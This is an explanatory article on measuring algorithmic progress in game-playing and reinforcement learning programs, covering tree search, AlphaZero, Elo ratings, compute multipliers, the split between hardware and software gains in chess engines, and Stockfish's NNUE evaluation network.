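# Algorithmic progress in game-playing and reinforcement learning agents

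## What does it mean for a game-playing or learning program to become more efficient?

Game-playing programs choose moves in games such as chess, Go and poker. Reinforcement learning agents learn to act from the rewards they receive while interacting with an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot. The two families overlap, and research on them goes back about seventy years (Plaat, *Learning to Play*, 2026). The chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go professionals, by four games to one. Specialists had expected it to take at least another ten years for a program to play that well.

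A program can get stronger because its makers gave it more compute, meaning the amount of calculation it uses, or because they found a method that makes better use of compute. Algorithmic progress means that better methods reach the same performance with less compute or less data. If a new program also runs on a faster machine, a match against an old program can't show how much of the improvement came from the method. To measure that, researchers can choose a level of play and compare how much compute or data the old and new methods each need to reach it.

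### Looking ahead

Most chess programs combine tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies, with an evaluation function, which scores a position without searching further. In minimax, the simplest kind of tree search, the program tries every sequence of moves to some depth, scores the final positions, and works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move.

Alpha-beta search reaches the same answer as a full search with less work. Suppose the program has already found a move that keeps the game level. If it then finds that one reply to a second move wins the program's queen, it can skip the other replies to that move. With 30 legal moves in every position, a full search six moves deep (counting each side's moves) ends in 729 million positions. Alpha-beta needs to score only about 54,000 of them if it always tries the best move first. Real programs cannot order moves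 perfectly, but they get closer by using a shallow search to order the moves for a deeper one. They also store positions in memory, so they can evaluate a position once even if they reach it by two different routes.

Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, samples lines of play instead of searching them all. It simulates many games from the current position, choosing moves that have done well so far more often while still trying some it has rarely explored. It averages the results beneath each move, whereas minimax passes the value of the single best line back up the tree. The method greatly improved Go programs, but they needed another ten years and the addition of neural networks to beat the champions.

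Evaluation functions have changed too. The version of the chess engine Stockfish that won a computer championship in 2016 added up features that people had designed, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, each with its own weight. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) replaced this hand-designed evaluation with a neural network in their program AlphaZero. For each position, the network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move and guides the search, and a value, which estimates the final result. Some programs use a separate network for each output. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network because its errors tend to cancel out over many positions, whereas minimax carries the largest error up to the root of the search.

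AlphaZero learned by self-play, that is, from games against itself. For each move it ran 800 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search and then chose in proportion to how often the search had visited each move. After the game, training adjusted the network to reduce a loss:

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result (+1, 0 or −1) and v is the value the network predicted. The vector π contains the search's move probabilities, and p contains the network's own. The last term keeps the network's weights θ from growing too large. Search plays better than the network alone, so the network always has a somewhat stronger player to imitate, and its improvement makes the next round of search stronger.

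The comparison with Stockfish also shows why the unit of compute matters. AlphaZero searched about 80 thousand chess positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million. By that measure, AlphaZero was nearly 900 times more efficient. But each of its evaluations meant running a deep network on specialised chips, so a comparison in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic on decimal numbers) would give a very different result. Counting positions is fair only between programs that use about the same amount of compute on each one.

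### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward (often zero) and arrives in a new state. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions, and a value function estimates the reward it can expect from a given state onwards. The agent produces its own training examples by acting, whereas a supervised learning program is given a ready-made set of labelled examples. What the agent can already do therefore affects what it gets to learn from.

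Q-learning is the method behind many Atari agents. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s, and after every step it corrects that estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The reward is r, the new state is s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. If the old estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the best estimate in the new state is 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.2, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The estimate then moves a fifth of the way from 5 to 10, to 6.

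An agent also has to try actions that look inferior, or it would never find out that one of them is better. Agents commonly pick a random action one time in ten. Suppose that in the new state the agent randomly picks an action it values at only 4. Q-learning still uses the 10, the value of the best action. It is an off-policy method because it learns the value of the best known behaviour while the agent does something else. An on-policy method learns the value of what the agent does, so it would use the 4, and the estimate would fall from 5 to 4.92.

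The distinction matters for efficiency because an off-policy method can learn from experience that an older version of the agent collected. The agent can store its past steps and learn from each of them many times, which is called replay. The replay ratio is the number of learning updates per step of new experience. But Plaat notes that the maximum in the formula tends to produce overestimates, and that on-policy methods are usually more stable when a neural network does the estimating. A table is enough for his textbook example, a taxi on a small grid with 500 states, but a network is hard to avoid in a video game because no table could list every possible screen.

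Agents can also learn from a model, which predicts what the environment will do next. In chess or Go, the rules are a perfect model. Elsewhere the agent has to learn one from experience. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which learns a model and plans with it. An agent can practise with a model instead of the real environment if the model's predictions are good, but accurate models are often hard to build.

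### Three resources

Efficiency can mean using less of any of three resources. The first is play-time compute, which the agent uses each time it chooses a move. In board games, search uses most of this compute. The second is training compute, which developers use once to produce the agent. Published figures for training compute usually exclude the failed attempts and tuning before the final run. The third is interaction with the environment, which researchers count in steps or, for Atari games, in frames (single screen images).

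A learning program is more sample efficient when it needs less interaction with its environment to learn. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, defines sample efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of samples an algorithm needs to reach a given score on a given task. Simulated games produce samples quickly and cheaply. Robots are slow, fragile and expensive to run, so the amount of interaction a method needs may decide whether it can be used on them at all.

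Developers can often trade one resource for another. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents on the board game Hex and then varied how much search each one did when it played. On a 9×9 board, every tenfold increase in training compute reduced the play-time compute needed for the same strength by a factor of about fifteen, until the search covered only a single position. An agent that needs little compute at play time may therefore have a better method, or may just have been trained for longer.

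An agent can also need less interaction but more training compute. Suppose two agents reach the same score in a game. Agent A plays 1,000,000 steps and makes one learning update per step. Agent B plays 250,000 steps and makes eight updates per step, for a total of 2,000,000 updates. B is four times as sample-efficient as A but needs twice as many updates. If each step takes one second on a real robot, B finishes practicing in about three days and A in nearly twelve, so the extra updates are probably worthwhile. In a fast simulator, where steps take very little compute, B needs more compute overall. Dorner acknowledges that larger networks and repeated use of the same samples may account for part of the gain in his Atari figures.

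### The Elo scale

Atari games come with a score. In a two-player game the result depends on the opponent, and the usual measure is the Elo rating, a scale on which the difference d between two ratings predicts the expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player rated d Elo points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where the expected score is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. A 100-point lead gives an expected score of 0.64. A 400-point lead gives 0.91, so the stronger player scores about ten points for every one the weaker player scores. The same formula converts a match result into a rating difference. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none in its 100-game match against Stockfish, a score of 64 out of 100, which puts it about 100 Elo points ahead under the conditions of that match.

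On this scale, only the differences between ratings have meaning. Adding 500 points to every rating would leave each prediction unchanged, so ratings don't reflect an improvement that all players share. Human chess players may have improved this way recently. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) examines 3.9 million tournament games from before and after the autumn of 2020, when a much stronger free chess engine came out. The share of draws rose from about 24 to 28 percent, a pattern typical of higher-rated players, while the distribution of ratings hardly changed. The study did not observe who used engines, so the cause is an inference, but a shared gain would not show up in ratings whatever caused it. Comparing programs from different decades therefore requires games between them or a common reference point. For Hex, Jones used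 a program that plays small boards perfectly as the reference point and set its rating to zero.

Strong chess programs often draw, so a large difference in compute between them can show up as a small difference in Elo. In correspondence chess, where players may consult engines, about 95 percent of games between top-rated players end in a draw, according to *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (Glickman, 2025). Elo treats a draw as half a win and half a loss, and ratings at the top stagnate. Elo also assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, which need not hold.

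To convert Elo points into compute, one needs to know how many points extra compute adds. In Jones's Hex experiments, a tenfold increase in compute added about 500 points over the range where strength was still rising, or about 150 points per doubling. At that rate, a new method that gains 150 points at equal compute helps as much as doubling the compute. A more direct test is to play with time odds, giving the weaker engine a multiple of the stronger engine's thinking time and raising that multiple until the two score evenly.

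### Multipliers, doubling times and the choice of level

The compute multiplier is the number of times more compute an older method needs to match a newer one:

compute multiplier = compute of the older method / compute of the newer method, at equal performance

If the newer method came T months later and efficiency grew at a steady rate in between, the time in which it doubled is:

doubling time = T × ln 2 / ln(compute multiplier)

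In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020), who popularised this approach for neural networks, estimate that AlphaZero needed one-eighth of the training compute that its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, had used about a year earlier to reach the same strength at Go. That is three doublings in efficiency, or one about every 4 months. Any two points are enough to calculate a rate, however unusual the period between them. Hernandez and Brown warn against comparing this figure, which rests on one group's work over a short time, with the pace of a whole field.

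One could instead fix the compute and compare scores, but scores are hard to interpret. Doubling a video game score need not mean playing twice as well, whereas reaching the same score with half the samples has a clear meaning. Fixing performance, however, requires someone to choose the level, and that choice can greatly affect the measured gain in efficiency, as an invented example shows.

| Score to reach | Older method's compute | Newer method's compute | Compute multiplier |
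|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 80 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 95 | never reaches it | 40 | undefined |

If the methods are three years apart, the doubling time is 36 months at a score of 50 and about 11 months at a score of 80. Both figures are correct, because the newer method helps more with the hard part of the task than with the easy part. No single doubling time can describe that improvement. Dorner's estimates for Atari, for instance, range from 10 to 18 months depending on which older agent's score he uses as the target.

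Measured efficiency gains also depend on how long the older system was trained. Training usually improves a system quickly at first and then slowly. If the target is the older system's final score, the comparison counts all of its slow late training, while a newer system may reach that score early in its own run. Hernandez and Brown found that their main result, a 44-fold reduction in the compute needed to match the image classifier AlexNet, would have been 30-fold if AlexNet's makers had stopped training about a third earlier, at almost the same accuracy.

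The bottom row of the table is the hardest to deal with because a record of savings at a given level starts with the first system to reach it, and so leaves out whatever made that system possible. Hernandez and Brown suggest that scaling up an early Atari agent to play Go could have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo, or more. If so, the largest single gain in the history of computer Go came before the record begins. The figure is a guess, since nobody has tried it, and it assumes that the older method would eventually have reached AlphaGo's level. It might not have. Dorner doubts, from the shape of its training curve, that the same kind of agent would improve even at Atari with billions of frames to learn from. Hernandez and Brown propose measuring how performance grows with compute in smaller runs and extrapolating. Jones's work supports this for Hex, where results on small boards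 predicted the compute that larger boards would need, but he tested it only up to 9×9, and an extrapolation cannot reveal a plateau beyond the last measurement.

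## How much of the rise in chess engine strength came from software rather than hardware?

Chess offers unusually good evidence on this question because chess programs have played rated opponents for more than half a century and many old versions still run on modern computers. Even so, estimates of software's share of the progress range from 12 percent to about 70 percent. Most of that disagreement comes from people measuring different things, and some comes from the difficulty of comparing programs that are hundreds of Elo points apart.

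### What the rating lists record

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has rated chess programs since 1984 by playing them against each other for thousands of games at tournament speed on standard hardware, which it replaces from time to time. Hippke (2021) reports in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* that the top program in 1984 had a rating of 1631 and ran on a 4 MHz processor. The leader in 2020 ran at 3.6 GHz. The rise in SSDF ratings therefore includes gains from both software and hardware.

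The problem is clearest in the SSDF list's 2008 ratings. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the year-end leaders from 1984 to 2018 and found steady progress except in 2008, when the top rating rose by about four years' worth of progress. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, traced the jump to two simultaneous events. The association moved some programs to a processor with twice the speed and four times the cores, and a strong new program, Rybka 3, took the lead. Rybka 3 also caused a large jump on two other rating lists that did not change their hardware at that time, but the SSDF jump was roughly 120 points bigger. The average program on the SSDF list gained about the same amount from the new machine.

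One of the other lists, the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), adjusts thinking time so that every program gets the equivalent of a fixed time on one reference processor. A rise at the top of this list should therefore come almost entirely from software. For example, Rybka 4.1 was rated about 200 points above Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006. Ratings can still move for other reasons. In early 2012 all the top programs on the third list lost about 200 points at once, which Grace attributes to a change in the organisers' method.

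### Subtracting the hardware

When a rating list reflects improvements in both hardware and software, one can estimate how much hardware added and credit software with the rest, as Grace did. From 1985 to 2007, the top SSDF rating rose by about 50 Elo points a year. The hard part is working out how many of those points came from faster machines, which depends on how much a program's rating rises when its compute doubles.

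One estimate of the gain from faster hardware draws on an experiment from the 1970s, in which the builder of the chess machine Belle played versions of it against each other that differed only in search depth. Each extra level of search added about 200 points for ratings between 1400 and 2000. Other researchers estimated that a program needs six times the speed to search one level deeper. Together, these figures imply a gain of about 77 points per doubling of speed. But the gain per level shrank above a rating of 2000, which programs had passed by the early 1980s.

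The 2008 hardware change gives a much lower estimate of the gain from doubling processor speed. Grace starts with the 120 points that the average program gained, then subtracts about 30 for the move to a 64-bit operating system and 30 to 60 for each of the two doublings in the number of cores. That leaves 0 to 30 points for the doubling of processor speed, whereas chess forum users usually quote about 60.

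Hardware's estimated share of the progress depends heavily on how many rating points each doubling of speed is assumed to add. Suppose, for illustration, that speed doubled every two years. Hardware would then account for about 38 of the 50 points gained each year at 77 points per doubling, 30 at 60 points, and 15 at 30 points, a range of 30 to 77 percent. Grace concludes that the estimates are "very noisy" but consistent with hardware having supplied about half of the progress. They are also consistent with a wide range of other shares.

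Engine designers faced the same uncertainty when forecasting progress. *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* (Regan, 2019) describes two opposite predictions from 1990. One group concluded from extensive self-play experiments that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not reach world championship level in the foreseeable future. The team behind Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, projected that searching only a few levels deeper than Deep Thought did would produce a rating of 3400. In Regan's view, Deep Blue fell between the two predictions.

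Grace applied the same method to Go, where programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades. (In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board as a handicap.) Progress was uneven. In one competition against strong young players, the handicap that the best programs needed fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in a single year, but it also went three years without changing. In experiments with several Go programs, doubling the compute added about 100 Elo points, so a program won about 65 percent of games against an identical copy with half the compute. The gains were smaller at higher levels.

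Grace again puts hardware's share at around half, but the evidence is weaker than for chess because she had little information on which machines the programs used. Developers could choose their own hardware and tended to bring bigger machines to more important tournaments. She could estimate how much strength a doubling of computing power added, but not how many doublings there had been.

### Fitting a line through the history

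Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, avoided having to assume a value for each doubling. They collected records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and, for the 31 with usable data, fitted a line relating strength to compute, which they count in positions searched per second:

Elo = 1078 + 242 × log₁₀(compute)

In chess, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 242 rating points, or 73 per doubling. Differences in compute accounted for 88 percent of the variation in rating. The study attributes the other 12 percent to all other factors, including algorithmic improvements that did not depend on compute. Across 104 Go programs from 1990 onwards, the gain was almost the same, at 246 points per tenfold increase, but compute accounted for only 49 percent of the variation.

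The 12 percent figure is the lowest published estimate of software's contribution to chess, and it is almost certainly too low. Software and hardware improved over the same decades, so programs with more compute usually also had better methods. A line that relates rating to compute alone cannot separate their effects. If compute doubles every two years, each doubling adds 60 points to any given program, and better software adds another 20 points a year, then ratings rise by 100 points for each doubling of compute, and every program falls exactly on the line. Compute would "explain" 100 percent of the variation even though software had produced 40 percent of the gain.

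Thompson and colleagues mention that the Deep Blue team, when planning its machine, expected a tenfold increase in speed alone to add 200 points. The historical record shows 242 points for the same increase. Software may explain the difference, although the Deep Blue figure was a rough projection for one machine.

Thompson and colleagues acknowledge part of this in their conclusion, where they credit compute "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". They also removed the shared trend by comparing changes in rating with changes in compute from one program to the next. For Go, a tenfold increase in compute was still associated with a gain of 209 points, with a standard error of 37. For chess, the estimate fell to 93 points with a standard error of 55, and compute accounted for only 3 percent of the variation. They describe the relationship as statistically significant in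 every field they studied, but the chess estimate in this check is only 1.7 standard errors from zero. They note that the check is severe, since programmers may need several years to make full use of new hardware.

In the regression, each tenfold increase in compute accompanied a gain of about 240 points, but that gain includes the effect of any software improvements made at the same time. The regression is therefore better for describing the historical trend than for dividing credit between hardware and software.

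### Playing the programs against each other

The most direct approach is to play matches with time odds. Hippke did this first with a single program, Stockfish 8, which dates from 2016. He played it against a copy with half the time, then played that copy against one with half as much again, and continued for twelve halvings. He ran 100 games at each of the early steps and 1,000 at the later ones. These are five of the twelve results:

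| Positions searched per move, before and after halving | Elo lost |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million → 8.7 million | 14 |
| 2.2 million → 1.1 million | 35 |
| 273,000 → 137,000 | 53 |
| 34,000 → 17,000 | 277 |
| 8,500 → 4,300 | 335 |

The individual steps are noisy. Some of those left out of the table break the pattern, and a match of 100 games can easily be wrong by 20 points even if nearly all the games are draws. Overall, though, halving the compute weakens a program greatly when it has very little and hardly at all when it has plenty. A single figure such as 60 or 70 points per doubling can therefore be right only for a certain range of compute, and that range varies between programs. In a similar experiment with another engine, Houdini 3, the gain from doubling fell below 70 points at about 4 million positions per move, compared with about 1 million for Stockfish 8.

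Hippke then matched these speeds to the home computers of earlier years. By his estimate, Stockfish 8 could have played at Kasparov's level on a good 1997 PC. PC programs did not reach that level until about 2006, so better software alone would have allowed it nearly ten years earlier. The estimate is rough because he did not adapt Stockfish 8 to old processors or their small memories, and he says that for most years his match between speed and date could be off by a factor of a few.

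Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) describes running Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, on a new computer against a modern Stockfish. Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games, which showed only that the gap was very large. From the two programs' ratings, Hippke calculated that a draw would occur about once in 2,200 games. He therefore compared two programs closer in strength, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021.

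Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much compute (range 30 to 35) to match Stockfish 13. Over the eight years between the two versions, the speed of a good consumer processor running Stockfish on all its cores rose about eightfold, from about 10 million positions a second to 78 million. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times the compute raised its rating by 189 points. The gap between the two versions was 379 points on the CCRL list and 631 points in the Stockfish developers' own tests, which play versions of the engine against each other.

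A 32-fold gain is five doublings and an eightfold gain is three, so by this count software supplied five of the eight doublings, or 62 percent. Hippke instead divides the 189 points by 379 and by 631, and concludes that compute explains 30 to 50 percent of the Elo progress and algorithms explain 50 to 70 percent.

These percentages answer a different question. The gaps of 379 and 631 points are between programs on equal hardware, so they contain no hardware gain. Dividing 189 by 379 shows how much of the software gap the faster computer could make up. To find hardware's share of the whole advance, from Stockfish 3 on a 2013 machine to Stockfish 13 on a 2021 machine, one has to add the two gains together:

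| | Doublings of compute | Elo, CCRL list | Elo, developers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from hardware | 3 | 189 | 189 |
| Gain from software, on equal hardware | 5 | 379 | 631 |
| Part of the software gap that new hardware closes | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Hardware's share of both gains together | 38% | 33% | 23% |

In the last row, software accounts for 62 to 77 percent of the gain, somewhat more than Hippke estimates. The Elo columns are only approximate, because an eightfold increase in speed probably adds less to Stockfish 13's rating than the 189 points it added to Stockfish 3's.

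The columns disagree partly because a doubling of compute does not add a fixed number of Elo points, and partly because the two Elo gaps come from different sets of opponents. The Elo figures are also inconsistent with each other. If the first three doublings gave Stockfish 3 a total of 189 points, or 63 each, and five doublings closed the whole gap, then the last two must have added 95 points each on the CCRL scale, or 221 each on the scale of the developers' tests. Returns to compute normally shrink, so the 631-point gap from the developers' tests is almost certainly not on the same scale as the 189 points. The 32-fold figure avoids this problem because time odds do not depend on a rating scale.

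Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less, but expected the result to hold for slower ones. The comparison also does not count the compute used to train the small neural network that Stockfish 13 uses to evaluate positions.

### Testing at both ends

Hippke's match between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 asks how much compute an old program needs in order to play at a modern level. But old programs were never meant for so much compute, so the result may exaggerate how much software improved for the machines of its time. Paul Christiano's *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) set out a way to find out. Christiano, an AI researcher, divides progress into better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. He offered prizes of up to $10,000 for running two matches:

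- Run the old engine on the hardware of its time, and find how little compute the new engine needs to beat it.
- Run the new engine on the hardware of its own time, and find how much compute the old engine needs to beat it.

The match on old hardware measures how much software improved at the task the old programmers were working on. The match on new hardware also includes any adaptation to bigger computers. In Christiano's invented example, the new engine needs only 1 percent of the old hardware to equal the old engine, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware to equal the new one. Software would then have improved 100-fold on old hardware and 10,000-fold on new hardware, with adaptation accounting for the other factor of 100.

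There are practical reasons to expect adaptation to matter. Asked about his Stockfish 8 results, Hippke explained that programmers tune their engines for competitions, where a program searches many millions of positions per move, and test changes in fast games that still allow a few million. Programmers no longer try to make engines strong at a few thousand positions per move, so the match on old hardware probably understates progress.

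A fair test also has to control what each engine can look up. Christiano wanted to give the new engine only as much memory as the old machine had, and to exclude books of opening moves and tables of solved endgames if making them took more compute than the old programmers had available. These things seem to have fairly small effects. Hippke estimates that the largest endgame tables add about 50 points. The Stockfish project found that smaller tables, for positions with up to six pieces, added about 15 points to versions from before 2020 and only 3 to Stockfish 15. Memory matters mainly when it is very short. When the project cut the engine's store of evaluated positions from 64 megabytes to 16, it found no measurable loss in one-minute games, but cutting the store to 1 megabyte lowered the engine's rating by 48 points.

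Christiano later used Hippke's measurements to compare Stockfish 8 with Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship. He chose Stockfish 8 because it does not use a neural network, so he did not have to account for training compute. A team could have won in 1995 while spending about 50 times less on compute with the newer software, or well over 1,000 times less with modern hardware instead. A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings and a factor of 1,000 is about 10, so software accounts for at most 36 percent of the combined improvement by this measure.

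Christiano added that the answer reverses if the target is the level of play reached in 2015, because the old program could hardly reach that level with any amount of compute. Hippke's curve for Stockfish 8 suggests the reason is that doubling compute adds very little strength once a program has plenty, so software is almost the only way to improve further.

Other comparisons at a modern level also favour software. Regan cites a 2014 match in which a then-current engine on a smartphone beat a much older engine on hardware fifty times faster, winning four games and drawing two. Six games are too few to measure the gap, and the company that published the result also sold the winning engine, but the older engine should have won if software had barely improved.

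The largest figure comes from a forum post, *Software vs hardware* (Uski, 2022), which quotes a Stockfish developer's remark in a chat group. The developer estimated that a top processor and Stockfish from 2010 would need over 4,000 times as long to match an analysis by their 2022 counterparts. He attributed a factor of about 400 to software and 10 to hardware, which would make software's share 72 percent, measured in doublings. The post contains no match results to support the factor of 400, so it is best treated as an informed guess.

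Another user in the same thread raised the more basic objection that software and hardware evolve together. Stockfish's neural network runs well on recent processors because they have instructions that process many numbers at once, and it loses some of its advantage on older processors. Part of the software gain therefore depends on newer hardware, so the gain cannot be attributed entirely to either one.

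### Draws, openings and the choice of opponent

The best recent data come from the Stockfish project, which has played tens of thousands of games between Stockfish 14, from 2021, and Stockfish 17, from 2024. In some matches the older version got up to eight times as much time. The table shows Stockfish 17's lead in Elo points:

| Time for Stockfish 17 | Opening positions | Equal time | Stockfish 14 gets 4× | 6× | 8× |
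|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds per game | unbalanced | 165 | 42 | 7 | −18 |
| 10 seconds per game | ordinary | 108 | 11 | −5 | −15 |
| 60 seconds per game | unbalanced | 164 | 88 | 63 | 46 |
| 60 seconds per game | ordinary | 72 | 19 | 12 | 7 |

Each player gets a small amount of extra time per move. In ten-second games, Stockfish 14 needs about six times as much time as its opponent to draw level. In one-minute games, it is still behind with eight times as much, and the project estimates that it would need about 16 times as much. No games were played with that much extra time, but the estimate is reasonable because going from four times to eight cut the opponent's lead from 88 points to 46, and another doubling would nearly remove it.

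With unbalanced openings, Stockfish 17 leads Stockfish 14 by almost the same number of points in fast and slow games, but the compute multiplier is more than twice as large in slow games. Stockfish 14 already has more time in slow games, so it gains less from each doubling of compute. Hippke's 32-fold figure also came from fast games, so it may well understate what Stockfish 13 gained over Stockfish 3 at tournament speed. Stockfish 17 came out about three years after Stockfish 14, so efficiency doubled about every 14 months as measured in fast games and about every 9 months as measured in slow games.

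The choice of openings affects the measured lead because strong engines draw so often. In one-minute games from ordinary opening positions, the two versions tied 62 percent of their game pairs, in which they play the same opening twice and swap colours. From unbalanced positions, in which one side starts with an advantage, they tied 15 percent. With fewer ties, the measured lead rose from 72 points to 164, even though the programs and the time were the same. The project also reports how much more time the weaker version needs for an even match, because openings affect that figure much less.

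Draws also limit how far ratings can rise. Regan considers a strong engine that can draw some fraction of its games against any opponent, even a perfect one. If it draws half its games and loses the rest, the opponent scores 75 percent and so can be at most 191 points ahead. If it draws nine games out of ten, the limit is 35 points. Elo gains shrink as engines approach that limit, even if programmers are still finding ways to get the same play from less compute.

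The measured gain also depends on the opponents. A new version of an engine usually gains more against its predecessor than against a mixed field, as with the 631 points in Stockfish's own tests and the 379 on the CCRL list. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, ratings from different pools of opponents are hard to compare, and measuring small differences accurately takes tens of thousands of games.

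In 2025 the Stockfish project reported that version 17.1 had gained up to 20 Elo points over its predecessor. It later reported gains of up to 46 points for version 18 (January 2026) over version 17, and up to 44 points for version 19 (later in 2026) over version 18. These tests compared versions of the same engine on equal hardware, so the gains come from software. If 42 points are worth about one doubling of thinking time, as they were for Stockfish 14 in one-minute games, versions 18 and 19 each roughly doubled the engine's efficiency.

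Independent ratings can hide software gains between engine versions. In a hobbyist tournament in February 2026, SCCT (2026) rated Stockfish 18 at 3803 and Stockfish 17 at 3800, with a margin of error of five points. Each had played 1,176 games against a field made up mostly of Stockfish versions, and 73 percent of their games were draws. With so many draws, Stockfish 18 could rate only three points higher even if it needed substantially less compute to match Stockfish 17. A match with time odds between the two versions would measure any such saving.

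## What did neural networks add to chess engines?

Stockfish and its main rival, Leela Chess Zero, both use neural networks, but they balance network size and search speed differently. Leela, an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero, runs a large network on a graphics processor and searches relatively few positions. Stockfish runs a very small network on an ordinary processor and searches far more. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine*, a post on a mathematics blog, gives speeds of 40,000 positions per second for Leela and 50 million for Stockfish. Stockfish searched about 100 million per second before its programmers added the network, which halved its speed but improved its evaluations.

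Leela and Stockfish use networks of different sizes because they search differently. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes how Leela follows AlphaZero in using its network to guide a Monte Carlo tree search. Stockfish kept its alpha-beta search, which gets its strength from evaluating many positions, so it needed a network that takes very little computation to run.

### How Stockfish's small network works

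Stockfish's network is an efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE. Programmers first used the design in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced the network's addition in August 2020, ahead of Stockfish 12. Neighbouring positions in a search differ by only one move, so the network can reuse most of its calculation for one position in the next.

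Each input to the original network represents one true-or-false fact, such as "White's king is on e1 and a white knight is on g1". There are 64 squares for the king, 64 for the other piece, and ten kinds of other piece (five for each side), which makes 40,960 inputs (Näf, *NNUE*). A second set does the same for Black's king. At most 30 inputs in each set can be true at once, because a chessboard never holds more than 30 pieces besides the kings.

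Each input has a list of 256 weights. To evaluate a position from scratch, the engine adds up the lists for all the true inputs. This gives 256 totals for each king, and the two sets form the accumulator.

Suppose White now moves the knight from g1 to f3. In each half of the accumulator, one input becomes false and another becomes true. The engine subtracts the list for the knight on g1 and adds the list for the knight on f3, so it handles two lists instead of as many as thirty. A capture takes one more subtraction. A king move changes every input in that king's half, so the engine has to add up that half again.

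The later layers turn the 512 totals into 32 numbers, then another 32, then a single score. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, a page from a chess programming wiki, these layers have 512 × 32, 32 × 32 and 32 × 1 weights, or 17,440 in total. The first layer has about 10.5 million, so nearly all of the network's weights are in the layer where the engine has to use only a few of them after each move.

The Stockfish project measured the benefit of incremental updates by switching them off in a 2023 development version. Speed fell from about 1.29 million positions per second to 0.70 million, and the engine lost about 68 ± 9.5 Elo points. The network gives the same evaluations either way, so the whole loss came from the extra arithmetic. Speed fell by less than half because the search and the later layers take as long as before.

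### How much stronger Stockfish became

In August 2020, the Stockfish project tested a version of its engine that used the network against an otherwise similar version that used the hand-written evaluation. The network version won by 93 Elo points over 60,000 ten-second games on one processor thread, and by 89 points over 40,000 longer games on eight threads. It won even though it searched at half the engine's former speed, as Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*. If halving the speed lowered the engine's rating by 60 or 70 points, the network's better evaluations would add roughly 150 points when both versions searched the same number of positions.

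The project later held tournaments among Stockfish versions 7 to 15, with five seconds per player per game and three different sets of openings. The table shows the average gain per release in Elo points:

| Opening positions | Versions 7 to 11 | Version 11 to 12 | Versions 12 to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| unbalanced | 58 | 174 | 74 |
| ordinary, three moves deep | 60 | 217 | 68 |
| ordinary, eight moves deep | 52 | 174 | 58 |

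Version 12, which introduced the network, gained about three times as much as a usual release. This was about twice the gain the project measured in August 2020. Possible reasons for the difference are that the games were shorter, the release included other changes to the engine, and the project had expected its networks to improve quickly. Gains after version 12 stayed slightly above the earlier average, so the network did not leave later versions with less to gain.

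The same tournaments allow a rough conversion of the 174-point gain into compute, because each version also played with a 20 percent time advantage. That advantage was worth about 40 points to Stockfish 11 with unbalanced openings. The gain equals a little more than four such advantages, which compound to about 2.2 times as much time. The true compute multiplier is probably larger, since each further increase in time adds less strength than the one before.

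### Threat inputs and the processor

The original inputs recorded only where pieces stood. Stockfish 18 added inputs for threats. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025), a log of Stockfish development versions, describes a threat as a pair of pieces in which the first attacks the square of the second. The network no longer has to work out these attacks in its small later layers. But one move can start or end several attacks at once, for instance when a knight moves out of a rook's way, so the engine has more lists to add and subtract.

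The programmers have since been cutting back the threat inputs. In February 2026 they removed threats against kings, which saved 13 megabytes and about 0.8 threat updates each time the engine updated its accumulator, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726* (2026). The engine passed tests for lost strength over about 80,000 games. Stockfish 19 also dropped redundant threat inputs. Version 18 also changed the search, so its overall gain doesn't show how much the threat inputs contributed.

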